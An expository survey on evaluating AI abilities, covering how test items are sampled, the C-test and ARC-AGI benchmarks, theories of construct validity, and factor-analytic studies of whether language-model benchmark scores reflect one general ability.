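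None of the four taxonomies has yet passed such a test across all its categories. Burnell and colleagues say there are good theoretical reasons to expect each faculty to matter in practice. For example, a system that cannot plan should struggle with long, multi-step tasks. But they say researchers still have to demonstrate these relationships empirically.

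## How are exercises chosen to represent an ability?

After defining an ability such as planning, an evaluator still has to find exercises that represent it. Hernández-Orallo gives this as one reason why AI researchers were slow to test abilities. Testing a task is easier because the task comes with its own exercises.

### From a definition to a set of items

Suppose an evaluator wants to test planning in language models. She defines planning as working out in advance a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, where earlier actions affect what is possible later. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, suggests also stating what an ability excludes if people disagree about its definition. The evaluator might add that repeating a memorised plan does not count as planning.

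She then limits the test to errands in a town, with three to twelve stops, shops that close at different times and occasional surprises such as a blocked road. It will not cover controlling a robot's arm or negotiating with other people.

The evaluator next needs to choose a sample. Suppose she has 1,000 errand problems, of which 900 go as expected and 100 include a surprise. If she takes the most common problems first, developers can predict her choice and specialise in it, as Hernández-Orallo points out. A random sample of 50 is less predictable but would include only about five problems with surprises. He suggests instead grouping similar problems, drawing enough from each group, and weighting the results by group size. If a model solves 80% of 25 ordinary problems and 40% of 25 problems with surprises, its estimated score on the full set is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40%, or 76%. Using 25 problems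 with surprises also gives her a much more reliable estimate of how well the model handles surprises than using five would.

Testing a system on new problems usually reveals more about its ability than repeating the same ones. Machine-learning researchers often run a method ten times on each of 20 problems, and Hernández-Orallo argues that they would learn more by running it once on each of 200. In the extreme case, a model always solves the same 60% of problems and never solves the rest. Repeating a problem then gives no new information, so the standard error (the typical gap between the estimated and true score) is about 11 percentage points with 20 problems and 3.5 with 200.

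The problems should also vary in difficulty, because a problem that every model solves, or that no model solves, doesn't show how the models differ. They should vary in format too. Burnell and colleagues warn that quirks in a task's structure can raise or lower scores, for people as well as machines, and recommend mixing multiple-choice questions with open ones and single questions with longer exchanges.

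Finally, the evaluator removes auxiliary demands or measures them separately. Bean and colleagues suggest testing any required background knowledge directly, and letting a model try again when it may have got only the format wrong. For the errand test, the evaluator would first check that the model can read a list of opening hours.

### Why "representative" needs a range and a weighting

A company that wants to know how well a model sorts customer emails can treat last year's emails as the population. If the model sorts 80% of a random sample of 500 correctly, its accuracy on all of last year's emails is probably within about 3.5 percentage points of 80%. Next year's emails may differ, but the company can sample those as well.

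Planning has no such population, because nobody can list every situation that calls for it, and some of these situations don't exist yet. It is also unclear how to weight them. A test that weighted them by how often they occur would include far more shopping trips than military campaigns, which a general would not want.

The choice of weights can change which model gets the higher overall score. The table gives invented scores for two models on three kinds of planning problem.

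| Kind of problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything known in advance | 90% | 70% |
| Some facts missing | 50% | 60% |
| Plan must change midway | 30% | 60% |
| Average, weighted 80/10/10 | 80% | 68% |
| Average, weighted equally | 57% | 63% |

Both averages are correct, and neither is the models' "real" planning score. A test can represent errand problems with three to twelve stops, with equal numbers of each kind, but it can represent planning in general only if someone specifies what range of problems that covers and how much each part counts. Error bars don't settle the choice of range, because they reflect chance variation in which problems were drawn from the range already chosen.

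### What a test leaves out and what it lets in

The psychologist Samuel Messick described two ways a test can fail to represent its construct. It can leave out part of the construct, which he called construct underrepresentation, or its scores can depend on something irrelevant, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. Irrelevant features can make a test too hard for some test-takers or too easy for others.

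The errand test could fail in both ways. Suppose the evaluator writes 40 problems in which every fact is known at the start and nothing goes wrong. A model could score 100% and still be unable to revise a plan when a road closes. The evaluator might reply that revision is a separate ability, since her definition covers only planning before acting. If so, she should say this alongside the score, because most readers would expect a good planner to cope with a closed road.

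Now suppose that some shops close at "half seven", which means 7:30 in Britain. A model that takes it to mean 6:30, like the equivalent German phrase, will make a sensible plan for the wrong hours and lose marks. The test also has an accidental shortcut that makes it too easy. In 30 of the 40 problems the shops are equally far apart, so visiting them in order of closing time works whenever any order does. A program that only sorts closing times would score at least 75%.

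These errors can cancel out. If a model gains six marks from sorting and loses six by misreading the clock, its total is the same as if neither problem existed. Correcting one error can also introduce another. Replacing each story with a table of times would remove the confusion about "half seven", but the model would no longer have to work out which facts matter. Whether that leaves out part of planning depends on the definition of planning.

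### Isolated items and realistic ones

A puzzle with numbered stops and a table of times isolates planning fairly well, so a failure on it probably reflects poor planning. However, doing well on the puzzle may not predict how well a model will organise a conference with a calendar, a budget and forty emails. A test that uses a real conference is much closer to actual use, but a failure on it is hard to explain because the model might have planned badly, misread an email or clicked the wrong button.

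Realism doesn't make a test representative of an ability. Problems about organising a conference represent conference organising, and generalising from them to planning needs the same justification as generalising from puzzles. Burnell and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test.

An evaluator can also present the same planning problem in increasingly realistic settings. Suppose a model solves 85% of the problems as tables, 80% as stories and 40% on a working booking website. This comparison isolates the effect of the setting only if the planning stays the same. If the website reveals prices one page at a time, the model must also plan what to look up, so harder planning may explain part of the drop.

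### What benchmark designers do

Bean and colleagues studied how researchers make these choices. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for language-model benchmarks narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining articles and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an existing one.

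Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. Contested definitions therefore affect about 37% of all the benchmarks, although the paper's recommendations give the figure for the whole set as 47.8%. Of the benchmarks, 61.2% measured a composite of several parts, which Bean and colleagues would prefer to test separately.

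Benchmark designers often chose exercises for convenience. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% used only data that happened to be available, and another 27.0% relied partly on such data. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, including 7.0% that used it exclusively. More than half (55.2%) used at least some targeted sampling, in which designers define a range of problems and deliberately select from it. Fewer than 10% included complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query.

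Borrowed questions can have hidden limits. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well it will do with larger numbers, which language models find harder.

The review recommends that designers define what they are measuring, measure nothing else, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the claim that the test measures what it should. The first two recommendations correspond closely to Messick's two failures. For GSM8K, the benchmark of school word problems, Bean and colleagues recommend rating how much reading and how much logical reasoning each problem requires. They also suggest accepting an arithmetic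 expression as the answer, so that a slip in calculation doesn't count as poor reasoning. They consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but want more clarity when people interpret it as a test of logical reasoning.

The percentages are less precise than they look, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 articles agreed only moderately, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. Even allowing for large errors, random sampling would still be rare.

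### Written, generated and withheld items

Most designers need people to write at least some of their items. In the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, writing items by hand was the most common way to produce them, at 43.3%. Experts can use their judgement about what an ability involves, but their habits also shape what they write, and they usually learn how hard an item is only after someone has tried it. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) predicts that as models improve, experts will struggle to write and check questions that are hard enough.

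The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998, avoids both problems by generating items from a formal theory. The test-taker has to continue a series of letters. For "a, d, g, j" the answer is m, and for "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" it is g, because two series alternate: one goes forward two letters at a time (a, c, e, g) and the other goes back one at a time (a, z, y, x). A small computer program produces each series, and its difficulty is a quantity called Kt, after the complexity theorist Leonid Levin:

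Kt(x) = min [ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p)]

Here ℓ(p) is the length in bits of a program p that produces the series x, τ(p) is the number of steps it takes, and the minimum is over all such programs. A 10-bit program that runs for 16 steps gives 10 + log₂ 16 = 14. This sum measures the work of searching for the pattern, because there are 2¹⁰ possible strings of 10 bits, and running each for 16 steps takes 2¹⁴ steps in all. The two series above have difficulties of 9 and 12.

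The designers also required each item to be "unquestionable", meaning that no other program of similar length fits the letters shown but continues them differently. They would reject "a, b, b, c, c" because the next letter is c if the nth letter of the alphabet is written n times, but d if a is written once and each later letter twice.

Abilities have no natural weighting, and a theory of this kind does not supply one, so test designers still have to choose. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed testing agents in all computable environments, each weighted by 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that describes it. A 10-bit environment would count about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. Hernández-Orallo (2014) objects in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* that this gives too much weight to a few simple environments, and that the weights depend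 on the programming language used to describe them. The C-test instead uses the same number of items at each level of difficulty, and its designers can count all levels equally or give harder ones more weight.

In early experiments, people did worse on items with higher calculated difficulty, and their C-test results correlated with their IQ scores. But as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) notes, critics object that the items are static, since the test-taker never acts on anything. Sanghi and Dowe later wrote a simple program that did well on similar IQ questions. The theory gives evaluators a fair way to sample letter series, but it doesn't establish that letter series cover the range of situations that intelligence involves.

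Hernández-Orallo has since updated the test so that a series can draw on general knowledge. One series consists of the first letters of the symbols of the chemical elements: H, H, L, B, B, C and so on. A hint in plain English, such as "chemical elements", replaces the computer program. The less probable a small language model rates the hint after seeing the start of the series, the greater the hint's length in bits. A hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 is 10 bits long, and if the small model then needs 1,024 tokens to continue the series correctly, the difficulty is 10 + log₂(1,024), or 20.

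Of 151 generated series, 51 passed all the checks with the best of three small models. Across twelve examinees, from small open models to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, difficulty and success had a correlation of −0.79. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a fitted curve puts the chance of success below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest item is rated at 380. So a small model can help produce and grade questions that much stronger models usually fail, though few items are that hard. The theory's contribution is harder to judge, because the number of bits needed for the hint alone had a correlation of −0.78 with success, and even the improbability of the letters shown reached −0.68. The checks also narrow the range of items, since a small model can continue every surviving item with a suitable hint.

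Animal-AI, the simulated arena whose competition Burden and colleagues analysed, relies on hidden test tasks. For the first competition, in 2019, the organisers published the arena and its objects, including walls, ramps and food, and entrants could train their agents on any layouts they liked. The organisers adapted the hidden tasks from animal experiments, which use rewards instead of instructions, so agents needed no language. Hiding the tasks meant that entrants could prepare only for the arena in general, but it did not ensure that the tasks were a good sample. Hernández-Orallo had already warned that psychologists do not choose tasks for animals systematically, and that some, such as memory tasks, would be too easy for machines.

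| Strategy | Who or what sets the range | How designers know the difficulty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts write items | The writers' judgement | By trying the items on people or models | Reflects the writers' habits |
| A theory generates items (C-test) | A formal language and a set of checks | By calculation, before anyone tries them | Covers only what the theory describes |
| Designers withhold test tasks (Animal-AI) | A published environment and a hidden selection | By trying the tasks on people, animals or models | Hides the sample without making it representative |

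Designers can combine these strategies. The best-known example of handwritten items that are also kept secret is the ARC series.

### ARC: three attempts at one construct

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce skill with enough data or programming. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. On this view, if two systems start with the same knowledge, one that learns a game from three examples is more intelligent than one that needs three million.

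Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a hidden rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each design feature matches part of the definition. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so practice on one should help little with the next. The solver sees only a few examples of each rule, which limits its experience. The puzzles assume only basic ideas that almost everyone has, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so nobody should benefit from knowing more than others.

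The score followed the definition less closely than the puzzles did. It was the percentage of puzzles solved, regardless of how much training or computation a system had used. A system trained on a million imitation puzzles could get the same score as one that had never seen a coloured grid, although their ratings would be very different under Chollet's definition. Hernández-Orallo, who has a rival test, makes the related criticism that Chollet's theory is not actually used in ARC, where people design most of the items by hand and judge difficulty by human performance.

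*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the ARC-AGI benchmarks, reports that most AI approaches stayed below 20% on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024, when the best competition entry reached 55.5%. That December, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when given about 172 times as much computation. By 2026 the best models had reached about 98%.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the grid format but used puzzles in which several rules interact, to make sheer computation less effective. Its designers tested the puzzles on people and kept those that at least two people solved within two attempts. They also began publishing how much each system spent per puzzle, which brought the reporting closer to Chollet's idea of efficiency. The best entry in the 2025 competition, which limited computing resources, scored 24%.

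ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to act to find out both the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The score therefore now includes how efficiently the player acts, but not how efficiently it was trained.

The designers also paid more attention to the range the games cover. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats two games as probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If two games each take 100 lines to solve, for example, a shared program of 100 lines or fewer would suggest that they overlap too much. The designers also avoided games that only repeat one mechanism at larger sizes, and they kept the games' descriptive names private to avoid revealing the goal. People should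 be able to finish each game in about 20 minutes.

Whether all three versions measure the same thing is debatable. The survey describes them all as focusing on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that runs the series, lists abilities that only the third version requires, including exploration, planning, memory and working out what the goal is. This change can be read as filling a gap in the earlier versions, since Chollet's definition always covered more than static puzzles. On that reading, ARC-AGI-1 scores, whether low or high, are weaker evidence about machine intelligence than many people have taken them to be.

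According to the report, every version also aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Choosing exercises this way helps find what machines still lack, but it represents an ability poorly. Suppose a model can solve 600 of 1,000 puzzles that people find easy, and the designers keep only the 400 it fails. The model then scores zero on a test of something it can do 60% of the time. A low score at launch therefore partly reflects how the designers chose the exercises.

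### After a test is solved

ARC-AGI-3 has followed the same course as the earlier versions, but faster. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best model scored about 0.5% at launch and 62.7% in September 2026, with the foundation's standard harness. This rise could mean that models have become better at learning, or that developers have trained them on similar games. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) notes that final accuracy on the grid puzzles doesn't show which capability produced a success. Reporting the resources a solver used also doesn't show whether its grasp of a rule would hold if the puzzle changed.

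A test may still be good even if models score highly on it. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the leading models' scores were bunched together. They conclude that small differences between scores become hard to interpret, not that the benchmarks are invalid. A saturated benchmark can still measure weaker models.

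A solved test refutes some claims. Anyone who held that no language model could infer an unfamiliar rule from three examples has to drop that claim or explain how the models succeeded without inferring the rule. Solving the test is much weaker evidence that the models have the ability as Chollet defined it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle and not general intelligence. It also notes that the benchmark's designers keep substantial control over how the tasks change. If they replace each solved version with tasks that machines still fail, no score could ever count as success.

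The designers could avoid this by stating the range in advance and setting aside part of the sample. If models that score 98% on ARC-AGI-1 did equally well on new grid puzzles written to the same rules, that would show they can handle this range and haven't just learned the published items. To test whether the models acquire other skills efficiently, evaluators would need problems without grids, such as learning an invented language or an unfamiliar tool. They would also need to choose these problems before anyone knew which ones the models could solve.

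## How can one check that a test measures the ability it names?

BBQ is a benchmark designed to measure social bias in language models. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that it can't be determined from the text. Desai, Truong and colleagues point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) that a model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly. Evaluators can't tell which from the answer alone, so they have to look at how BBQ scores relate to other evidence.

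A test has construct validity to the degree that evidence and theory support interpreting its scores as a measure of the ability it names. Choosing representative exercises helps, but the evaluator still has to check what the scores reflect. Psychologists have given three main accounts of what makes a test valid.

### Three accounts of construct validity

In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the first account of how to check this. Freiesleben (2026) explains in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that, on their account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations among constructs and observable results. A researcher might expect reasoning scores to rise with working-memory scores, to predict success in untangling legal cases, and to be unrelated to emotional intelligence. A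 reasoning test is valid to the extent that its scores fit these expectations. The researcher doesn't have to decide whether reasoning exists as a distinct thing inside the test-taker, because "reasoning" names a position in the network and its meaning changes when the network changes.

Samuel Messick gave the second account in 1989, and Michael Kane later refined it. They ask whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of a score. Suppose a model solves 80% of 200 logic puzzles. Anyone who concludes from this that it can help with contract disputes has to argue that the scoring was correct, that the 200 puzzles are representative of others like them, that solving them takes reasoning, and that contract disputes take the same kind of reasoning. The evidence might justify one use of the score but not another. Messick also counts the ethical consequences of using a test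 as part of its validity. The account requires only a well-supported interpretation, so it leaves open whether the ability is real.

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden gave the third account in 2004. For a test to be valid, they argued, the attribute it measures must exist, and differences in that attribute must cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions because temperature exists and differences in it change the reading. If nothing in a language model corresponds to reasoning, no benchmark can validly measure its reasoning, however well the scores predict other results.

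Suppose a "reasoning" test really measures vocabulary, and current models with large vocabularies also happen to reason well. The scores have all the expected correlations, so the test passes on Cronbach and Meehl's account until someone adds a relation that separates reasoning from vocabulary. For Messick and Kane, the scores may support predictions about current models but not about a new kind of model that reasons well with few words. For Borsboom and his co-authors, the test was never valid, even if nobody noticed.

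### The argument for networks

Freiesleben argues that language-model benchmarks need the first account. He thinks no one can currently meet the demands of the causal account. Researchers who study the internal workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as recalling facts about Paris or doing addition, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben considers it too restrictive to conclude that models have no measurable abilities, because talk of abilities helps people describe and predict what models do. He objects that Messick and Kane offer little help in saying what reasoning is. Kane himself accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network.

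Freiesleben therefore wants researchers to write down the network before they build a benchmark. For reasoning, they would list its component tasks, such as continuing a sequence or completing a syllogism, and say how reasoning should relate to other abilities. They would then build a benchmark for each task and check that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task. Finally, they would combine the results into a reasoning score and check whether it correlates with measures of other abilities as expected. He suggests starting from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy of human abilities and revising it where models differ from humans.

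Some of the hierarchy's relations will probably need immediate revision. Wang, Jiang and colleagues note in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) that people who think quickly tend to have high cognitive ability, while the fastest language models are typically the smallest and not necessarily the most intelligent.

A correlation between reasoning and working memory also doesn't rule out a model with very high reasoning scores and very low working-memory scores, though Freiesleben describes such a model as a conflict with the theory. A correlation describes how scores vary across many models, so one exception doesn't refute it. Even many such models might not refute it. If three models score 90, 92 and 94 on reasoning and 10, 12 and 14 on working memory, the correlation is perfect. Anyone who believes that reasoning requires working memory has to add that requirement to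 the network separately, for instance as a minimum level of working memory.

Borsboom, whom Freiesleben quotes, raises the more basic objection that few psychological terms can be identified unambiguously by their relations to others. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks contain few relations because it is hard to give the same people many tests, whereas a model can take any number of them. But Freiesleben's proposal works only if benchmarks for different abilities correlate differently with other tests. If reasoning and knowledge benchmarks had the same correlations with everything else, researchers could swap the two labels without changing the network, so they couldn't use it to tell which benchmark measured reasoning.

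### Ability or answer format?

Correlations with other tests provide two kinds of evidence that a test measures the ability it names. Strong correlations with tests of the same ability are convergent evidence, and weaker correlations with tests of different abilities are discriminant evidence. For example, scores on a planning test should correlate strongly with scores on other planning tests and less strongly with scores on memory tests.

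Scores on two tests can also correlate because the tests share a method, such as multiple-choice questions, even if they measure different abilities. To separate the effect of a shared method from that of a shared ability, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 that every ability be measured with every method. The table gives invented correlations for planning and memory, each tested with multiple-choice questions and with written answers.

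| | Planning, multiple choice | Planning, written | Memory, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, written | 0.30 | | |
| Memory, multiple choice | 0.80 | 0.20 | |
| Memory, written | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Two planning tests in different formats correlate at only 0.30, while a planning test and a memory test in the same format correlate at 0.80. The scores therefore mostly reflect how well models handle each format.

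An evaluator who used only part of this design could easily be misled and would learn little about planning or memory. If she used only multiple-choice tests, she would see the correlation of 0.80 and might conclude that planning and memory are one ability. If she tested planning with multiple-choice questions and memory with written answers, she would see the correlation of 0.20 and might conclude that they are almost unrelated.

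### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues looked for both kinds of evidence in 56 real benchmarks, which they ran on 53 models from 31 families. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Seventeen of the benchmarks test capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 test aspects of safety such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claims to measure, then compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models.

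They first dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. Four hardly separated the better models from the average ones. On the other four, models lost marks for the format of their answers. One of these, bAbI, tells models to reply with a single word but includes 52 questions whose answer is a two-step route, such as "west north". Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52.

Among the remaining 48, capability benchmarks that name the same concept generally agreed with one another, but many safety benchmarks did not. Correlations among bias benchmarks, among refusal benchmarks and among benchmarks for detecting unsafe content were often close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, since "bias" may cover several things that need not occur together.

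The capability benchmarks had weaker discriminant evidence. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with those on other reasoning benchmarks. Only the summarisation rankings were distinct from the rest.

The researchers also examined individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they estimated either a single ability per model or a separate ability for each benchmark, then used the estimates to predict whether held-back answers were correct. They measured accuracy by how often a correct answer received a higher predicted probability than a wrong one. Using two abilities instead of one raised this figure by an average of 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, 0.002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks, and 0.011 for mixed pairs. If reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities, the mixed pairs should have gained the most, but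 the reasoning pairs did.

The same method gave a much larger gain, 0.062, for pairs that combined a refusal benchmark with one for over-refusal, which measures whether a model rejects harmless requests. Desai and colleagues take this as a sign that the two concepts are distinct. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because models that score high on refusal tend to score low on over-refusal. A single tendency to refuse requests would produce this pattern, and a statistical model with one ability can't represent an inverse relation unless someone reverses one of the scores.

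The clearest evidence that a test's design affects its scores comes from bias benchmarks that cover both gender and race. Desai and colleagues found that scores on BBQ's gender and race questions agree more with each other than scores on two tests of gender bias do. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, the two gender tests should agree more.

They also compared the effects of concept and scoring format across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. A shared format predicted a higher correlation between benchmarks than a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they distinguished only between benchmarks scored by another language model and all others, format had a coefficient of 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. But in their list, a language model scores only refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, and it scores all but one of the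 refusal benchmarks, so format and concept are almost the same variable in this comparison. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, grouped with other multiple-choice tests, but it is a single case.

Correlations can still show that a test's name is misleading. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This fits the suspicion that models often fail the gym question because they reason poorly. The name matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only measure of bias for their recent commercial models.

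Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for the general tendency of strong models to do well on everything. This tendency could make reasoning and knowledge look like the same ability even if they are separate.

### How factor analysis works

Researchers can look for such a general tendency with factor analysis. The simplest version assumes that one hidden factor affects every test:

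x_j = λ_j · f + e_j

Here x_j is a model's score on test j and f is its level on the factor, both rescaled to have the same spread. The loading λ_j measures how strongly the factor affects the test, and e_j is whatever is peculiar to the test, including measurement error. If the factor is the only thing two tests share, their correlation is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 therefore imply correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The researcher starts with the observed correlations and looks for loadings that reproduce them. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the factor explains, which averages about 65% for these three tests.

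If one factor can't reproduce the correlations, the researcher adds more. Researchers often choose the number by parallel analysis, which compares each factor's size with what random scores would produce. The size, called an eigenvalue, is the number of tests' worth of variation the factor explains. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of economic benchmarks, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above 1.79, a value that random data rarely exceed. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so the study kept one factor.

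Many AI researchers use principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis that has no separate term for what is specific to each test. *One Capability or Many?* recommends factor analysis instead for questions of validity, because principal components mix the noise in individual benchmarks with what the benchmarks share. It also warns against forcing factors to be uncorrelated, because this can spread a strong general factor over several dimensions and hide it.

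### One factor or several?

The first such study of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) by Ryan Burnell and others, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which it labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. With so few models, the standard measures of how well the factors fitted the data fell short of the usual thresholds, although a Bayesian analysis served as a check. Comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so a general factor may lie behind all three.

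*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), by Ilić and Gignac, first tried to fit human categories such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge to the test scores of 591 models, but they did not fit. The scores instead fit a general factor that affected every test, plus a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The general factor explained 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in typical human samples. Ilić and Gignac called it "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence", because a claim of general intelligence would also need evidence from spatial tests.

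Later studies have also found one very large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first component explains almost 70%, although parallel analysis allows up to three components.

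There may also be smaller factors besides the large one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that one component explains 90% of the variation on five benchmarks. After it is removed, the harder mathematics and science benchmarks still correlate with each other, as do school arithmetic and programming. Correlations between these two groups become strongly negative. These results come from only 19 models and the remaining 10% of the variation. Removing a component that raises every score also makes some negative correlations unavoidable, because the remaining scores have to balance out across benchmarks.

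A bifactor model is a more direct way to look for smaller factors. It gives every item one loading on a general factor and another on a factor specific to its benchmark, so a researcher can see how much each benchmark adds beyond the general factor (*AI Cartography*, 2026). The model assumes that the general and specific factors are uncorrelated, which *AI Cartography* describes as unlikely for real capabilities.

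*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* concludes that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing, and proposes more basic cognitive tests instead. One large factor does not show that language models have a single general ability, because several other causes could produce it.

### Does the general factor measure size?

Larger models tend to do better on most benchmarks. If planning and vocabulary each have a correlation of 0.7 with model size and are otherwise unrelated, they will have a correlation of about 0.49 with each other. Age has the same effect in children. In a sample aged four to fourteen, those with larger vocabularies will usually also run faster, but this doesn't show that a single ability underlies both.

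In an Oxford master's thesis posted online in February 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. Kearns used results for 4,395 open models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between question sets was 0.64. After Kearns controlled for each model's number of parameters, the average fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but most of it remains.

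Kearns then fitted four factor models, each with five factors. The simplest used the original scores and ignored model size. It had one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tests share. Parameter count predicted 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns's preferred version lets size influence the factors and rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for scores flattening near 100%. Here the three largest factors explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns labels each factor by the tests most strongly related to it, which range from simple counting and parsing to problems that require many steps. He concludes that leaving out size created the illusion of a general factor.

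Another of Kearns's models undermines this conclusion. It used the rescaled scores but left size out, and its three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the preferred version. The rescaling broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. This finding is still important because it means the apparent strength of a general factor can depend on the scale used for the scores, but it doesn't show that the factor was size.

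Including size gave better results on the two standard criteria that balance fit against complexity, but slightly worse results on the ordinary measures of fit. Kearns also tested whether his factors could predict the top fifth of scores on a question set that he had left out of the analysis. Their average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for principal components, a difference he reports as not statistically significant (p = 0.637). His method had the lower error on 12 of the 19 sets, and about 70% of the total improvement came from a single set, on the order of events.

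Predictions from size alone were much worse, with an average error of 3.561. The principal components predicted new results much better than the number of parameters did, which suggests that they were not just substitutes for it. Ilić and Gignac's figures also support this, since size explained only about 25% of the variation in their general factor.

Even if test scores correlated perfectly with model size, this wouldn't show whether size improves one general ability that raises every score or many separate abilities. If it improves a general ability, removing the effect of size would also remove part of what researchers want to measure. Similarly, a vocabulary test for children measures vocabulary even though older children do better on it.

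Controlling for model size is more useful for checking whether two tests share something specific. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) asked whether a translation of MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge, can replace locally written tests. They tested 29 models in five Nordic and Baltic languages, controlling for size and language proficiency. In four of seven comparisons, the translated score still clearly helped to predict the local one. For a set of Swedish entrance and licensing exams, it explained a further 12.8% of the variation. For questions about Swedish people and events, it added nothing significant. That was also the only test with open-ended answers, so, as in the invented table, one can't tell whether the content or the format made the difference.

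### Training data and the choice of models

Models also share much of their training data, and a developer with better data may improve a model's mathematics, reading and programming at the same time, even if the model uses unrelated methods for each. Contamination could also raise scores on ten benchmarks at once if the same web pages include the answers to all of them.

Researchers could separate the effects of training data from those of model size by training models of the same size on different mixtures of text. If adding mathematical text raised only mathematics scores, the general factor would look more like a result of developers improving everything at once. If it also raised scores on unrelated tests, a common ability would be more plausible. Correlations among finished models can't distinguish these explanations, and developers rarely disclose enough about their training data for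 anyone else to do so.

The correlation between benchmarks also depends on how much the sampled models differ in general strength. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a model's general strength and a separate talent for that benchmark. In a sample that mixes very weak and very strong models, general strength might have four times the variance of each talent, and two benchmarks would then correlate at 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. In a sample of similar models, where general strength has only a quarter of the variance of each talent, the correlation would be 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2, even though the scores are made up of the same abilities. Part of the difference between the human figure of 40% to 50% and the 66% for language models may therefore come from how widely the models vary.

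Many models on public leaderboards are also closely related. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. Kearns removed only the models with incomplete results, so his 4,395 models provide much less independent information than 4,395 unrelated models would.

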